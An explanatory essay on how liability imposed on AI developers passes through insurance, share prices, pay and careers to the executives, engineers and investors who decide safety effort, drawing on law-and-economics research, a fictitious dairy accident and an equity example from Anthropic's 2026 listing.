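# Whether liability costs reach the individuals who decide AI safety effort

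## How does a company's liability reach the people inside it?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. When a company does the harm, the company usually pays, through damages to the victims, fines to the state, or a settlement that ends the case before judgment. Payments that fall on the company and not on a person in it are called firm-level liability. But people decide how carefully the company works. In a business that builds artificial intelligence (AI), executives set launch dates and budgets, engineers and researchers design the tests, and investors supply the money and expect a return. Together they determine the company's safety effort, which is the time, money and computing power it spends, and the speed it gives up, to reduce the harm its systems may do. Whether firm-level liability changes safety effort depends on how much of the cost these people feel, or expect to feel,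 themselves.

### What damages and fines are for

Damages compensate victims, but economists put more weight on how the prospect of paying them changes behavior beforehand. A driver who speeds saves time but risks injuring someone else. If he must pay for the injury, he has a reason to consider that risk before he sets off. Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, argues that if compensation were the only aim, ordinary insurance would achieve it far more cheaply than courts do. He cites estimates that legal expenses and litigants' time cost at least as much as victims receive. The case for liability therefore rests largely on making people more careful. Fines create the same incentive, but the money goes to the state and no victim has to sue.

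Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Shavell notes that negligence is the dominant rule and that strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Sellers of goods also face products liability, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks* (2025) describes as a form of strict liability, though in practice the victim often has to show a defect.

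Liability matters most when the victims are strangers to the company. In a longer survey, also titled *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) explains that customers who see a risk pay less for the product, which gives the company a reason to reduce the risk even without the courts. Bystanders don't buy the product, so this incentive does not protect them.

### Why the company pays and not the employee

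Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) sets out the standard reasons for this rule. The first is that employees rarely have enough money to pay the full damages. Such employees are called judgment-proof, and they have no financial reason to care about damages beyond what they can pay. If victims could sue only the employees, the company would also have little reason to urge them to be careful, since its only cost would be somewhat higher wages to compensate them for the risk of being sued.

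An outsider may also find it very expensive to establish which of a company's many employees caused an accident, even when it is clear that one of them did. The company is better placed to find and discipline that person. If it cannot, it can still train staff, screen applicants or reorganise the work.

Kraakman writes that a culpable employee loses at most his job and whatever limited assets a civil suit can reach. Some scholars welcome this limit because managers who feared personal ruin might become far too cautious. The drawback is that the company must itself give employees an incentive to take care, through dismissal, withheld pay and a claim on whatever assets it can reach. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) show in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that these penalties may be much smaller than the harm.

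### One accident, followed through the company

Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) sells a large dairy an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to run its pasteurising line. Before the launch, an engineer asked for three more weeks of tests with faulty sensors, but the executive in charge refused because the launch date was already public. Some months later, a temperature sensor drifts, the agent misreads the alarm as noise and overrides it, and contaminated milk reaches shops in several states. Thousands of people fall ill, some die, and the harm totals $600 million. The case and its figures are fictitious.

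Some of that harm never leads to a claim. A family with two days of stomach cramps may blame something else it ate, or may suspect the milk but find that a lawyer costs more than the illness did. Shavell points out that when the harm is smaller than the cost of a suit, nobody sues, so the injurer has no reason to take a precaution, even one that would prevent an otherwise certain accident at a hundredth of the cost of the harm. Other victims may sue only the dairy, whose name is on the carton.

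Those who do sue the developer then have to win. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay written before the release of GPT-5, describes American law as holding an AI developer liable only if it skipped a well-established precaution and the plaintiff can prove that the precaution would have prevented the injury. A developer that ran the standard tests probably escapes liability. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* reports that many scholars of accident law expect such proof to be infeasible in ordinary cases because AI systems are so opaque. Courts also traditionally ask whether the defendant more probably than not caused the loss. If the evidence gives a 40% chance that the agent was to blame and a 60% chance that a dairy worker was, the developer pays nothing. Here, suppose the evidence is good and the developer settles for $450 million.

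Its insurer pays $50 million of this. Insurance creates moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. How much weaker depends on how the policy is priced. Shavell shows that if the insurer can see how careful the developer is and sets the premium accordingly, the developer still gains from every worthwhile precaution through a cheaper policy. If the insurer cannot see this, the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, and the developer has less reason to be careful because it no longer bears the whole loss. This effect is called insurance dilution, and insurers typically respond to it by leaving the customer with some of the risk. Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* defends the more optimistic view that insurers can reduce moral hazard by turning a vague threat of liability into a concrete list of safety measures.

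*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that insurers make about 90% of all payments to accident victims who bring tort claims. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks AI developers' existing policies probably cover most small losses. But catastrophic AI risks are largely uninsured, because policies limit the payment on each claim and exclude such things as war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers have also begun to write exclusions for AI itself.

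The remaining $400 million falls on the developer, if it can pay. Companies can be judgment-proof as well as people, and a developer that would go bankrupt at $5 billion has no financial reason to treat a $50 billion accident as worse than a $5 billion one. Limited liability means that its shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the victims bear the rest of the harm. Trout doubts that this is the main problem for the largest firms. He puts the most that insurers could cover for one company at roughly $20 billion, and thinks it extremely unlikely that a bill of that size would exceed what Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon could pay. Smaller developers could pay less, partly because much of their worth is in software and staff.

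If investors value this developer at $100 billion, a $400 million loss should lower the value of its shares by about 0.4%. The fall could be larger if customers leave or regulators step in, or close to zero if investors had expected the settlement. If the shares are not publicly traded, the loss may not show in their price until the next share sale, and by then other news may have obscured its effect.

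An executive who owns 0.5% of the company bears $2 million of its $500 million liability cost. That fraction is her pass-through. She may also lose a bonus or her job, unless she has already left. Trout cites sociological research finding that managers hold their positions for a few years and are judged on quarterly earnings, which suits them poorly to guarding against accidents that may come once in decades. Economists call the gap between the interests of owners and managers an agency problem.

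The engineer is the last person liability has to reach. The accident changes safety effort only if someone traces it to the missing tests, tells her to run them next time, and gives her the weeks and computing power to do it. The company might instead tell her to put fewer doubts in writing. Trout records the complaint that some insurers have encouraged similar behavior in their customers, including box-checking and hiding information.

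### The same calculation before the accident

Liability can deter people even if no accident happens, as long as they expect its cost when they decide. Suppose the tests the executive refused would have cost $3 million, including the cost of delay, and cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. The tests are worth $6 million to everyone combined, which is one percent of the harm. They are worth $4 million to the company, which is one percent of the bill it would expect to pay after insurance, so the company should run them.

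A bigger policy could reverse this. If the insurer covered $250 million of the settlement at a fixed premium, the tests would save the company only $2 million, so it would skip them. If the insurer lowered the premium by the $2.5 million it saves on average from the tests, they would again be worth running.

The executive's own stakes are much smaller. Through her shares, the tests save her $20,000 on average and cost her $15,000, which gives her a $5,000 incentive to run them. But a $200,000 bonus for launching on time gives her an incentive to skip them. An engineer with $1 million in shares has an expected gain of $40 and a cost of $30, and is unlikely to notice either. Shares alone can therefore align people's incentives with the company's and still give them little reason to act.

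### Four routes to three groups

A company's liability can reach a person through lost wealth, career damage, personal legal exposure, and pressure from owners or superiors. These affect executives, engineers and researchers, and investors to different degrees.

| Route | Executives | Engineers and researchers | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Shares, options to buy shares, bonuses | Shares, some of them still due to become the employee's own over the coming years | Value of the stake, down to zero and no further |
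| Career | Dismissal, a harder search for the next post | Dismissal or a cancelled project, a lighter threat where rivals are hiring | A fund manager's record with the fund's own backers |
| Personal legal exposure | Suits by victims, regulators or shareholders | Possible, but with limited assets to collect | Very little, because of limited liability |
| Pressure | From the board and large shareholders | From managers | Mostly exerted by investors on others |

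Kraakman observes that companies with enough money invariably shield their managers from personal lawsuits, by insuring them or promising to cover their costs. This weakens what seems to be the most direct route. Pressure from superiors can affect even employees who own no shares and fear no lawsuit. A researcher may spend a month on safety tests because a worried superior told her to. Such pressure can also reduce safety work, if the superior is worried about a competitor's launch.

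### Safety effort that outsiders cannot see

A court or an insurer can check whether a developer ran a standard set of tests or hired people to attack the model in search of weaknesses (red-teaming). But much of what makes a system safer is hard for them to check, such as how hard the red-teamers tried, whether anyone followed up an odd result, or whether a safety researcher got the computing time she asked for.

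Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives injurers too little reason to take care that a court cannot observe, because the court cannot include that care in the standard it enforces. His example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. He elsewhere puts research and development, which includes a good deal of AI safety work, in the same class. A developer can therefore meet the legal standard with the visible tests alone. According to Noema, a developer that had done the usual tests would probably escape liability for a scam run on a jailbroken model (one that a user has tricked past its restrictions), even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

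Under strict liability, a court does not need to observe how careful a company was. The company pays for the harm either way, so it gains from every precaution that works, even one a court could not see. Care is still hard to observe inside the company, where an executive cannot tell how attentive an engineer is any better than a judge can, and a shareholder knows less than the executive. An insurer is in much the same position, because it can base a premium only on what it can observe.

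Monitoring employees more closely may even cost the company money. Kraakman explains that when a claim depends on proving that an employee was careless, the company has a strong motive to keep its monitoring records from the court, and that it may monitor less if what it learns could make it more likely to have to pay. In the dairy case, the engineer's written request for more tests would be the best evidence the victims could hope for, yet a company serious about safety would want its staff to write such requests.

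### The two questions

Firm-level liability may not change safety decisions at all, because the cost can stop at many points between the victims and the engineer. An insurer absorbs the cost at only one of those points, so whether insurance makes much difference depends on how much would otherwise reach the people making the decisions. If little of a loss gets past the company's accounts, restricting insurance would mostly increase a cost that no decision-maker feels. If much of it reaches them, insurance may remove part of an incentive that was working.

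## What does economic theory say firm-level liability can and cannot do?

Economists who study vicarious liability start from a case in which a company and its employee can bargain freely and the employee has enough money to pay for any harm he does. The two will then take the same care and share the cost in the same way whichever of them is legally liable. Kornhauser (1982), in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability*, and Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, worked out when this result holds.

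### When it does not matter whom the law charges

As an invented example, suppose an accident by a delivery company's driver would do $20,000 of harm. By driving more slowly, the driver can cut the yearly chance of an accident from 3% to 2%, but he loses free time worth $100 to him. Slower driving is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $200.

If the law makes the driver pay for accidents, he slows down. He also asks for $500 more in pay, to cover the $400 he still expects to owe and the $100 of lost time. If the law makes the company pay, the company can require the driver by contract to repay it after an accident. He then faces the same possible loss, drives at the same speed and asks for the same $500.

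This assumes, among other things, that the driver can pay. If he has only $5,000, slowing down saves him $50 on average and costs him $100, so he won't do it. This is the usual argument for holding the company liable instead, and Kornhauser concludes that company liability leads to more care in private business. But the company still needs a way to influence a driver who cannot repay it.

Contracts must also be cheap to write and enforce. Sykes notes that negotiation can cost so much that an employer offers everyone the same standard terms. If those terms do not shift the cost of an accident, the party the law holds liable bears it.

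The company must either be able to see how careful the driver is or make his pay depend on accidents. Sykes explains that if it sees only the accidents, the driver can ignore an instruction to slow down, usually get away with it, and insist after a crash that he was careful. But tying his pay to accidents is difficult because most employees dislike risking a large part of their wealth, while shareholders who own small pieces of many companies hardly notice one court judgment. Leaving the whole risk with the company would therefore be cheapest, but it gives the driver less reason to slow down. An employer that wants him to bear some of the risk must pay him extra for it, and may settle for less care than it would ideally like.

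Much of this literature also assumes that whoever runs the company tries to maximise its profits. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, assume this too but concede that it fits public companies imperfectly, because managers there bear much of the cost of preventing wrongdoing and do not directly bear the company's liability for it. They think this makes corporate liability less effective but does not change which form of it is best.

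### The limits of dismissal

Polinsky and Shavell work out how much care an employee takes when the harm exceeds the worst penalty his employer can impose.

Suppose an employee spends an amount x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. The employee instead minimises x + p(x)g, where g is how much less he ends up with if there is an accident. He takes the right amount of care only if g equals h. If the company cannot make g that large, he takes too little, even though the company pays for all the harm and wants him to be more careful.

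In their numerical example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm. Care costs the employee $2,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, which reduces expected harm by $15,000. The company must leave him at least $30,000 on average, after the cost of any care, for him to take the job. Its harshest penalty is to pay him nothing if an accident happens. If it expects him to be careful, it offers $32,323, payable only if there is no accident. Care would raise his chance of collecting this by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to him. That is less than the $2,000 care would cost him, so he takes none.

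The employee would need to have about $67,000 at stake before taking care was worthwhile for him. If he thought there was only an even chance that the company would blame him, he would need to have twice as much at stake. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an employee may well expect to escape blame if he can hide his mistake or works in a team.

Charging the company more than the harm would generally not help, because liability for the full harm already gives it every reason to use the penalties it can impose on employees. Polinsky and Shavell allow some exceptions. If the company sometimes escapes liability, damages should rise to compensate. Higher damages might also persuade it to supervise employees more closely or pay them more.

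Their main remedy is for the state to punish the employee directly. A court can threaten to jail an employee who does not pay a fine, so he may borrow from friends and relatives to pay it. He has little reason to do that for an ordinary civil debt. In the example, a fine of $100,000 on top of the lost wages makes taking care worth $4,000 to the employee, so he does. The company has to pay him more to accept the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the court deducts the fine from the company's liability.

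Polinsky and Shavell make a case for imprisoning employees when even the largest fine they could pay is too small a deterrent, provided imprisonment does not cost society too much. They would punish employees only for negligence. An employee who can avoid punishment entirely by meeting a standard has a strong reason to meet it, so the threat can work without sending many people to prison. However, a court must then be able to tell how careful the employee was, which is often impossible in AI safety work. Polinsky and Shavell also warn that mistaken verdicts could make employees too cautious or discourage them from doing useful work.

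In 1993, they doubted that even top executives were worth several million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies. The executive in the fictitious dairy case has $500 million in shares, but even she could not pay for $600 million of harm.

### Paying employees enough to fear dismissal

A company can give employees more to lose from dismissal by paying them above the market wage. Shavell (1997), in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, gives the example of a nuclear plant operator who could earn $50,000 elsewhere. Paying him $70,000 may be worthwhile if the fear of losing the extra $20,000 makes him careful enough to reduce the company's expected liability by more than that amount.

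Shavell argues that companies will tend to pay too little extra. Suppose an operator should earn $120,000 instead of $100,000. The extra $20,000 is an expense to the company, but for society as a whole it only moves money from the company to the operator. Shavell also finds a range of damages within which raising the company's liability has no effect on care, because the company has used up its ordinary penalties but the damages are not yet large enough to justify a higher wage.

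This range is wide in the $500,000 example. A wage that put $67,000 at stake would cost the company $36,000 more per employee on average and reduce the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so the company would pay it only if the harm exceeded $1.2 million. Yet care costs $2,000 and is worthwhile for any harm above about $67,000.

Shavell considers these results mainly theoretical. Courts rarely know enough to adjust damages in this way, and higher damages would lead some employees who are already careful to take needless precautions. He recommends that courts ordinarily keep damages equal to the harm.

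High pay is not necessarily above-market pay. An AI researcher who earns a million dollars loses little if her employer dismisses her and she can earn the same at a rival next month. Arlen and Kraakman note that a high wage also doesn't deter someone who expects to lose his job unless he cheats.

### How liability can discourage a company from looking

Liability can give a company a reason to prevent harm, even if the company lacks the means. It can also give the company a reason not to look for wrongdoing. Jennifer Arlen made this argument about corporate crime in a 1994 article, *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and she and Kraakman later developed it into a comparison of liability rules.

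Some measures make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding without affecting whether the authorities discover it, such as better security at a pharmaceutical warehouse or pay that depends on long-run profits. Arlen and Kraakman find that strict liability works well for these measures, because the company usually knows better than a court which of them are worth the cost. Monitoring, investigation and reporting are different, because they also make the authorities more likely to catch whatever wrongdoing remains.

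Suppose five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect one offence in five. On average the company pays one fine. If it monitors, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half of the offences, partly because they can obtain the company's records. The company then pays one and a half fines on average, plus the cost of monitoring. It is better off not monitoring, and raising the fine gives it even more reason not to. Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a securities firm deciding whether to record its brokers' calls. They cite the Princeton Newport case, in which the government used a firm's own taped calls as evidence against it.

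Even when monitoring saves the company money, it may save less than the harm it prevents. Suppose monitoring reduces the offences from five to two, and the authorities detect a third of those that remain. The company now pays two-thirds of a fine on average instead of a whole one, so it saves a third of a fine. If the fine is three times the harm from an offence, to make up for the offences that go undetected, the company saves only the equivalent of the harm from one offence, though it has prevented three.

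The natural fix is to make liability depend on whether the company monitored. A company will monitor if it owes nothing when it monitors properly and can expect to pay twice the cost of monitoring when it doesn't. But a company that owes nothing can ignore the harm that still occurs, so it may expand a dangerous business too far or neglect precautions that courts have not required.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour a mixed rule. A company that fails to monitor, investigate or report pays a high penalty, and one that does all three pays a lower penalty that still equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. The American sentencing guidelines for companies have had this general structure since 1991, though Arlen and Kraakman consider them badly designed. A discount for reporting also makes a company's warning that it will report its employees more believable, because they have little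 reason to fear this if reporting would only get the company fined.

The rule works less well for monitoring that courts cannot observe, such as how closely anyone listened to the recordings. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongs, though they extend their basic conclusions to accidents under strict liability. For an AI developer, much depends on whether outsiders could trace the harm to its model without its help. If they could, finding a flaw early can only save the developer money. If they would need its logs and test results, the developer may save money by keeping fewer of them.

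### Can fines on a company deter short-sighted managers?

Some legal scholars doubt that fining a company has much effect on the people who run it. Arlen and William Carney argued in 1992 that managers who lie about their company's results are often trying to save their jobs at a failing business. Those managers may have left by the time the company pays for the lie.

Spindler (2017), in *Vicarious Liability for Managerial Myopia*, replies that the fine can still work through the shareholders, who decide how to pay the manager. In his model, giving the manager shares makes him work harder but also tempts him to exaggerate the company's results, because he can sell some of the shares before the truth comes out. The fine then falls on everyone who still owns shares, including him. If he sells half of his shares early, he stops exaggerating once the fine per share reaches the value of a share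 in a successful company. If he sells 90% of them, the fine per share has to be nine times that value.

If the fine is smaller, shareholders can prevent the lying by giving him no shares, but then he makes no effort either, so they have to weigh the profit from his work against the fines they expect to pay. Spindler shows that they make the choice that is best for society if the fine equals E/(1 − π), where E is the harm to outsiders and π is the proportion of shareholders who sell before the fine arrives. If the harm is $6 per share and 40% of the shares are sold before the fine arrives, the fine should be $10 for each share that was not sold.

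Spindler calls this outcome second-best because some lying continues whenever the work that comes with it is worth more than the harm the lying does. If shareholders could make the manager keep his shares until the truth was known, any fine at all would end the lying.

But his conditions are demanding. Shareholders must control the manager's pay. The regulator must catch every lie, never punish an honest company, and know how much harm the lies do. The fine also cannot exceed what limited liability allows the state to collect. The model concerns false reports, not accidents. The model is a good answer to the claim that short-sighted managers make corporate fines useless, but it is weak evidence that liability would work well for an AI developer whose worst accidents might bankrupt it or never lead to a claim.

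Spindler also finds that aligning managers' interests more closely with shareholders' can make society worse off if the fine is too low. Shareholders then become more willing to give managers shares and accept the lying that results. Aligning the two protects outsiders only if shareholders pay for the harm.

Owners may even want the wrongdoing. Mullin and Snyder (2005), in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, analyse crimes that profit the company and that employees commit only because it pays them to do so. In the dairy case, refusing to run more tests would similarly serve the owners if generous insurance had made the tests unprofitable. Fining the company is then the obvious response. Mullin and Snyder find that punishing employees as well adds deterrence when the company cannot pay a large enough fine. The company must then pay employees more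 to break the law, and a fine on employees can take that extra pay.

They acknowledge evidence that many crimes do not serve a company's owners. Large companies, and companies whose managers own smaller stakes, are more likely to have been convicted. Other researchers have read this as a sign that managers often break the law for their own benefit.

### Moral motives and norms

The models so far explain behavior by what each person stands to gain or lose. Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser, who helped develop this approach, now think it describes people badly. In an essay for ProMarket, they draw on psychological research to argue that people also care about the welfare of others and about their own good standing. But people make most ethical decisions quickly and intuitively, and usually in their own interest. They unconsciously adjust their view of a situation until they can take the profitable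 option and still think of themselves as decent.

The law can influence employees by establishing that some conduct is wrong, but only if their workplace makes this hard to ignore. Companies largely control whether it does. They can present legal rules as part of ethical work or as obstacles to profit. They can encourage such loyalty to the team that breaking a rule feels like helping colleagues, while the victims are distant and known only as statistics. Time pressure leaves employees little chance to think about their actions. When a company fails to discipline a high performer who breaks the rules, others learn that the rules do not matter much. People also tend to feel less guilt when they share responsibility for a harmful decision.

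Arlen and Kornhauser therefore want companies to be liable for all their employees' misconduct, with penalties large enough to remove any profit from it, so that companies have a reason to change how they organise work. They oppose letting a company off because it has a good compliance programme, since line managers, promotions and deadlines also influence employees. But they would give companies substantial rewards for reporting misconduct and helping to identify who was responsible. This is compatible with Arlen's earlier proposal with Kraakman, which reduces but does not eliminate the penalty for a company that monitors and reports misconduct.

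If Arlen and Kornhauser are right, liability could influence an engineer even if she pays almost none of it herself. A developer worried about damages might name her as the person in charge of the sensor tests and give her time to run them, and she might then feel responsible for doing them well. But their theory is about crime. Releasing an AI model after only the usual tests may violate no norm that its engineers recognize, so the law could rely less on guilt or shame to influence them. The theory also rests on general findings about how people make decisions, and Arlen and Kornhauser do not report a direct test of whether corporate penalties change employees' behavior in this way.

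### Rewarding what a company can measure

Even if liability persuades a developer's leaders to want more safety, they still have to get it from employees whose work they can only partly measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employee divides his effort between several tasks, and effort on one leaves less time or energy for the others. If the employer pays a bonus for the task it can measure, the employee shifts effort away from the ones it cannot. Their best-known example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and so spends less time encouraging curiosity.

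AI developers can often measure capability more easily than safety, using benchmark scores, speed and sales. Safety is partly the absence of accidents, which might not have happened anyway. Suppose a researcher earns an extra $50 in bonuses for each hour she spends improving benchmark scores, and nothing extra for investigating a strange test result. Even if she cares about safety, each hour she spends investigating the result costs her $50. If the company adds a bonus for every safety test she completes, she may run more tests and still not investigate the strange result.

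A similar problem arises in Spindler's model, where the same shares reward the manager for working and for lying. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that some corporate crimes are more common where pay or performance reviews depend heavily on short-run profits.

Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer may do best to pay a fixed salary for a job with several tasks, even if it can measure one of them very well. It can also put hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs and pay bonuses only to people whose work it can measure. For an AI developer, weaker bonuses would probably slow work on capability. A separate safety staff on fixed salaries would avoid some of that slowdown, but the executives who decide when to launch might still earn more by launching early.

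## How much of a liability loss falls on executives' and employees' shares?

People who work at frontier developers often hold most of their wealth in the company's shares, so they bear part of the cost when it pays damages. What a person gains through her shares from extra safety effort is:

ownership share × horizon weight × fall in the probability of a loss × size of the loss

The horizon weight is between zero and one. It equals one if the executive or employee bears her full part of the loss whenever it comes, and it is lower if she expects to sell some of her shares before the loss affects their price. The loss is what the company pays, ignoring insurance.

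### An example from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). This valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Sloan, in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO*, estimates that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his six co-founders each own about 1.3% of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports Amodei's share of the Class A stock alone, which is 3.2%. The 1.3% and $1.5 trillion figures also include other classes of shares and shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

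Now suppose that Anthropic could test a new model for longer before releasing it, and that the extra tests would cut the chance of a $10 billion liability loss by one percentage point. The delay would cost Anthropic 0.5% of its value, because rivals would win customers in the meantime, and the share price would fall at once. The figures for the tests are invented. Amodei's horizon weight is one half.

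Amodei gains 1.3% × ½ × 1% × $10 billion, or $650,000, from the tests. The delay costs the company $7.5 billion, and his part of that is $97.5 million, 150 times his gain. The company bears the whole liability loss whenever it comes, so it gains $100 million from the tests, and the delay costs it 75 times as much. Amodei's shares make him less willing than the company to run the tests, but the company would not run them either.

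This result depends mostly on the cost of delay. If the delay cost only $80 million, the company would come out $20 million ahead by running the tests. Amodei would still lose, because his share of the delay's cost would be $1.04 million and his gain would still be $650,000. With these figures, his short horizon changes the decision only if the delay costs between $50 million and $100 million. He and the company would both gain from the tests below that range and both lose above it.

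A bigger accident could also change the decision. If the delay cost $7.5 billion, the company would run the tests to cut the chance of losing $750 billion by one percentage point. Amodei would want them run only if the potential loss were $1.5 trillion, the entire value of the company. Because of limited liability, a loss larger than that would make no difference to him.

### Why the size of the stake cancels out

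Amodei's 1.3% stake scales both his gain from the tests and his loss from the delay. If he owned twice as much, he would gain $1.3 million and lose $195 million, and the loss would still be 150 times the gain. The ratio is about the same for an ordinary employee. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* cites a CNBC report that the typical Anthropic worker could be worth more than $40 million after the listing. An engineer with $40 million in shares owns 1/37,500 of the company. With the same horizon weight as Amodei, she would gain about $1,300 from the tests and lose $200,000 from the delay.

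Her small stake does matter when she bears some of the cost alone. Let s be her ownership share, w her horizon weight, Δp the fall in the probability of a loss, L the size of the loss, D the cost of delay to the company, and c whatever the tests cost her personally. She gains from the tests if

s × w × Δp × L > s × D + c

Dividing both sides by s gives

w × Δp × L > D + c/s

Her ownership share is now only the divisor of her personal cost. Suppose the tests cause no delay, but she has to give up several weekends, which she values at $10,000. Dividing that by her share of the company gives $375 million, far more than the $50 million on the left-hand side, so she would rather keep her weekends. For Amodei, the same $10,000 sacrifice divided by his share comes to only about $770,000, so he would make it.

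A small stake therefore explains why an engineer may not put in extra effort for the sake of her shares, or why a launch bonus may matter more to her than they do, but not why an executive would launch early when the company as a whole would do better to wait. For that, something has to change the executive's gain and cost from launching early by different amounts. A short horizon does this because it makes the executive give less weight to a later accident but not to an immediate rise in the share price. Pay in options can also do this.

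### Why options reward risk more than shares do

An option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share is worth more than that price, she gains the difference by buying it, and otherwise she lets the option lapse.

Suppose the fixed price is $83. If the company launches its model carefully, a share will be worth $90. If it launches early, a share will be worth either $130 or $40, with equal probability, so $85 on average. Someone who owns shares does better on average if the company is careful. Someone who owns options makes $7 a share from the careful launch, but either $47 or nothing from the early one, which averages $23.50. She does better on average if the company launches early, even though this makes the company worth less on average. And once the share price is below $83, she loses nothing more if a lawsuit lowers it further.

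This calculation assumes that she cares only about the average outcome. Stephen Ross showed in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004) that options do not make every executive more willing to take risks. A risk-averse executive with a large gain on her options may become more cautious to protect it.

*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) looked for an effect on safety by comparing chief executives' option pay with product recalls at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies whose chief executives received more option pay were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls. The relationship was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had held the job longer.

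This is some of the most relevant evidence from other industries because it concerns harm to customers and not just financial risk. But it is a correlation. A board that wants bold new products may give the chief executive more stock options to encourage them, and those products might fail more often however the chief executive was paid. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, since they happen only when someone finds a fault and decides to act on it. A careless company that never looks for faults may have fewer recalls than a careful one.

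Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) had a better way to separate cause from effect, though they did not study product safety. In *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, they used a 2005 change in American accounting rules that made options look more expensive in company accounts. Companies cut back sharply on options, but Hayes and her colleagues found little sign that the companies' investment and borrowing became less risky. Options may therefore affect risk-taking less than the simple example implies, and nobody has shown how much they would affect safety at an AI developer.

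### Selling before the loss arrives

Someone who holds only shares can still avoid part of a loss by selling early, as the manager in Spindler's model does, but how much she avoids depends on what the buyer knows. Buyers who could see that a company had skipped important tests would pay less for its shares, so she would bear the cost of the danger even if she sold years before the accident. If buyers could see nothing, she would pass that entire cost on to them.

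The horizon weight combines the two effects. Suppose an executive sells two-thirds of her shares before an accident, at a price that reflects a quarter of the danger. She bears the full loss on the third she keeps and a quarter of the loss on the two-thirds she sells, which adds another sixth, so her horizon weight is one half. Outsiders cannot see much of an AI developer's safety effort, so share prices probably reflect only a small part of it before something goes wrong. News of an accident should lower the price well before any court awards damages, so she has to sell before the accident to escape the loss.

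Executives at two American investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, had sold shares before the banks collapsed in 2008. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann 2010) used public filings to add up what the top five executives at each bank had received from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. The paper challenged many commentators' argument that bad incentives could not have caused the failures because the banks' leaders had lost fortunes in their own shares.

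The executives took out about $1.4 billion in cash at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman. Their shares had been worth roughly $800 million and $600 million at the start of the period, so they took out more than their original holdings were worth, even though the shares they still held lost nearly all their value. Most of the cash came from selling shares, which a ban on cash bonuses would not have prevented.

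Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann do not claim to have shown that pay caused the banks' decisions, and they accept that the executives may simply have been overconfident. Anyone with most of their wealth in one company also has an ordinary reason to sell some shares over eight years. The two chief executives, James Cayne and Richard Fuld, still lost around $900 million each on paper, which they presumably would have avoided had they seen the collapse coming.

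Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) compared many more banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. They found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. This suggests that giving executives a larger stake would not have made the banks safer, as the cancellation in the formula predicts when the stake multiplies the rewards of risk as well as its costs. Chief executives also generally did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis, which makes it harder to blame the crisis on executives who knew the danger and got out in time.

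### Grants and vesting at Anthropic

Anthropic said in the prospectus it filed before its listing that most of its executives' target pay consists of equity awards that vest over time, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026). As the awards vest, the promised shares or options become the executive's own on a set schedule. The company's stated aims are to retain executives and to align their incentives with long-term shareholder value.

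Amodei received about $18 million in 2025, of which $654,167 was salary. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that he was granted 1,717,000 restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares once conditions are met. A twelfth of them were due to vest in February 2026, and more each quarter afterward, provided Anthropic went public. At $83 a share, they were worth about $143 million. But Amodei held about 237 million shares after the listing, so the award was equal to less than 1% of the shares he held. Vesting can do little to make a founder think longer term when he already owns nearly all of his shares outright.

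It matters more for someone who joined later. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received options on 14 million shares when he joined in 2024. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. If he resigned today, he would normally lose his unvested options. But in October 2026 Anthropic signed agreements with him and the Amodeis under which some awards vest faster if the company dismisses them in certain circumstances. An executive dismissed after an accident might therefore keep shares she would have lost by resigning.

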